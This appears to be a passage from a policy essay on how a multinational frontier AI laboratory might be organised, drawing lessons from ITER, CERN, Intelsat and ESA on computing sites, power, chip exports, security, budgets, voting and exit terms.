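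In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argued for a less strict version, in which companies and countries would merge their efforts into one project far enough ahead to take its time on safety. The project would begin with secure chips and data centers, then work on safety, and only then pool research on making models more capable. Brundage admits that nobody has a detailed plan that suits the interests of both companies and governments. The Franco-German-Spanish fighter failed on this point because Dassault could build an aircraft without its partners and preferred to.

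Even a laboratory that wanted to go slowly would need to do some things fast. Requiring broad agreement among members before training a larger model makes waiting the default, which is reasonable if the model might be dangerous. Requiring the same agreement before managers can fix a security flaw would be harmful, because thieves could copy the model while the members deliberated.

### What is different about AI

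An AI laboratory would avoid several of ITER's problems. ITER needed large, unusual parts from different countries to fit together, whereas a laboratory can pay cash for thousands of identical chips, and its technicians can replace a faulty one. EuroHPC signed the contract for the JUPITER supercomputer nine months after opening the tender. Programmers in different countries can test a change to shared code the same day. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that researchers would not all have to move to one place.

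The computers are harder to spread out. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was divided among separate sites. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 170 to 230 days. Newer methods might do better, but using a few large sites would still be simpler, and most members would then not host one. Forethought proposes putting half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the eight other founders split their half equally, each would have about 6 percent of the total, similar to how ITER's members divided up the first wall.

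The need for electricity makes choosing a site harder. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Few places have that much power to spare, and a host that builds new power plants for the laboratory would expect something in return. Japan received twice its normal share of ITER's hardware for giving up its bid to host the project, and a country with cheap electricity could bargain just as hard.

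Paying cash for chips also does not guarantee delivery. Companies would already have ordered the current generation while governments were still planning, so Belfield suggests committing early to buy the next one. The US government would still control exports of the most advanced American chips. Forethought notes that American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programs, even though the United States led the organization.

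CERN never had to protect anything as valuable as a frontier model. According to Belfield, strong protection would involve windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, and checks on employees' finances, foreign relatives and travel. Researchers with other offers might refuse to work under these conditions, and those who stayed would work more slowly. Governments could impose the same conditions on private companies, which would reduce the joint laboratory's disadvantage.

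Governments will probably want their own companies to benefit, too. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents EFAI as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI research. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that the next day, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI projects. Companies can cooperate without fixed shares of the work, but when European governments funded new rockets, they gave almost all their money to their own companies even when no rule required it.

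Annual budgets would be at least as troublesome for a joint AI laboratory as they were for ITER. When Congress cut American funding for 2008, ITER could wait for the parts because nobody else was about to finish a comparable reactor. An AI laboratory would have competitors, and if it missed a year of chip purchases, it might never catch up with them.

### Rules that could help, and what they would cost politically

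Paying in cash would let managers choose the chips and suppliers, but much of the money would go to American chip companies, and Canadian or German ministers would have to defend that to voters. The laboratory could partly offset this by giving members computing time and access to models in proportion to what they paid. Space station partners similarly receive laboratory space and crew time instead of cash returns. EFAI's public computing time is a contribution in kind, but it should cause less trouble than a contributed magnet because researchers can often move their work to another machine.

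Managers also need the authority to spend the money. The council could approve an annual budget and let the director sign any contract worth up to, say, a tenth of it. With a budget of €10 billion, the director could then order €1 billion of chips without waiting for a council meeting. The drawback is that ministers would have to answer for purchases they had never approved, and sooner or later one would be a mistake.

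Dropping work quotas would let the laboratory hire the best company for each job. But countries without strong AI companies would get few contracts, and ESA's experience suggests that some of them would pay less or stay out. Intelsat found a useful compromise: members' companies received contracts in proportion to investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. To do the same, the laboratory would need someone independent to judge quality, and governments whose companies lost contracts would complain.

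Majority voting would stop one member from blocking a budget. Intelsat's 60-day rule could work well because it gives members time to agree, then makes the decision easier to pass. But a country might then have to pay for a model it had voted against, or accept risks from it. The largest contributors would be hard to overrule under any voting system, as CERN found with Germany and the United Kingdom.

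A central reserve would have helped both FAIR and the European XFEL. But if a €10 billion laboratory held a reserve equal to the 26 percent margin that the International Linear Collider's planners calculated for pricing errors, parliaments would have to approve €2.6 billion without knowing what it would buy. The reserve would also make the project look more expensive when its supporters most wanted the price to look low.

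Exit terms should match the life of the equipment. Belfield would have members decide every one to two years whether to build the next cluster, much as CERN's members approved one accelerator at a time. Members could be allowed to leave between clusters but required to pay for the current one in full, preferably in advance. Parliaments would lose some control over annual spending. The laboratory would also be less secure than ITER, because it would need its members' approval again every year or two.

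A departing member could also take much of the laboratory's work with it. ITER can keep the magnets that a member has delivered, but researchers who went home would still know how to train a model. Forethought proposes encrypting the models' weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Each government would then be paying billions for a model that it could not keep or run on its own.

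Founders in a hurry could leave some of this for later, as Intelsat's did. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim one that members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members accepted a similar arrangement because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink before the talks reopened. With AGI, the American lead might grow instead, leaving the other founders to renegotiate with a country that no longer needed them. They would therefore have good reason to insist on permanent terms at the start, even if that took longer.
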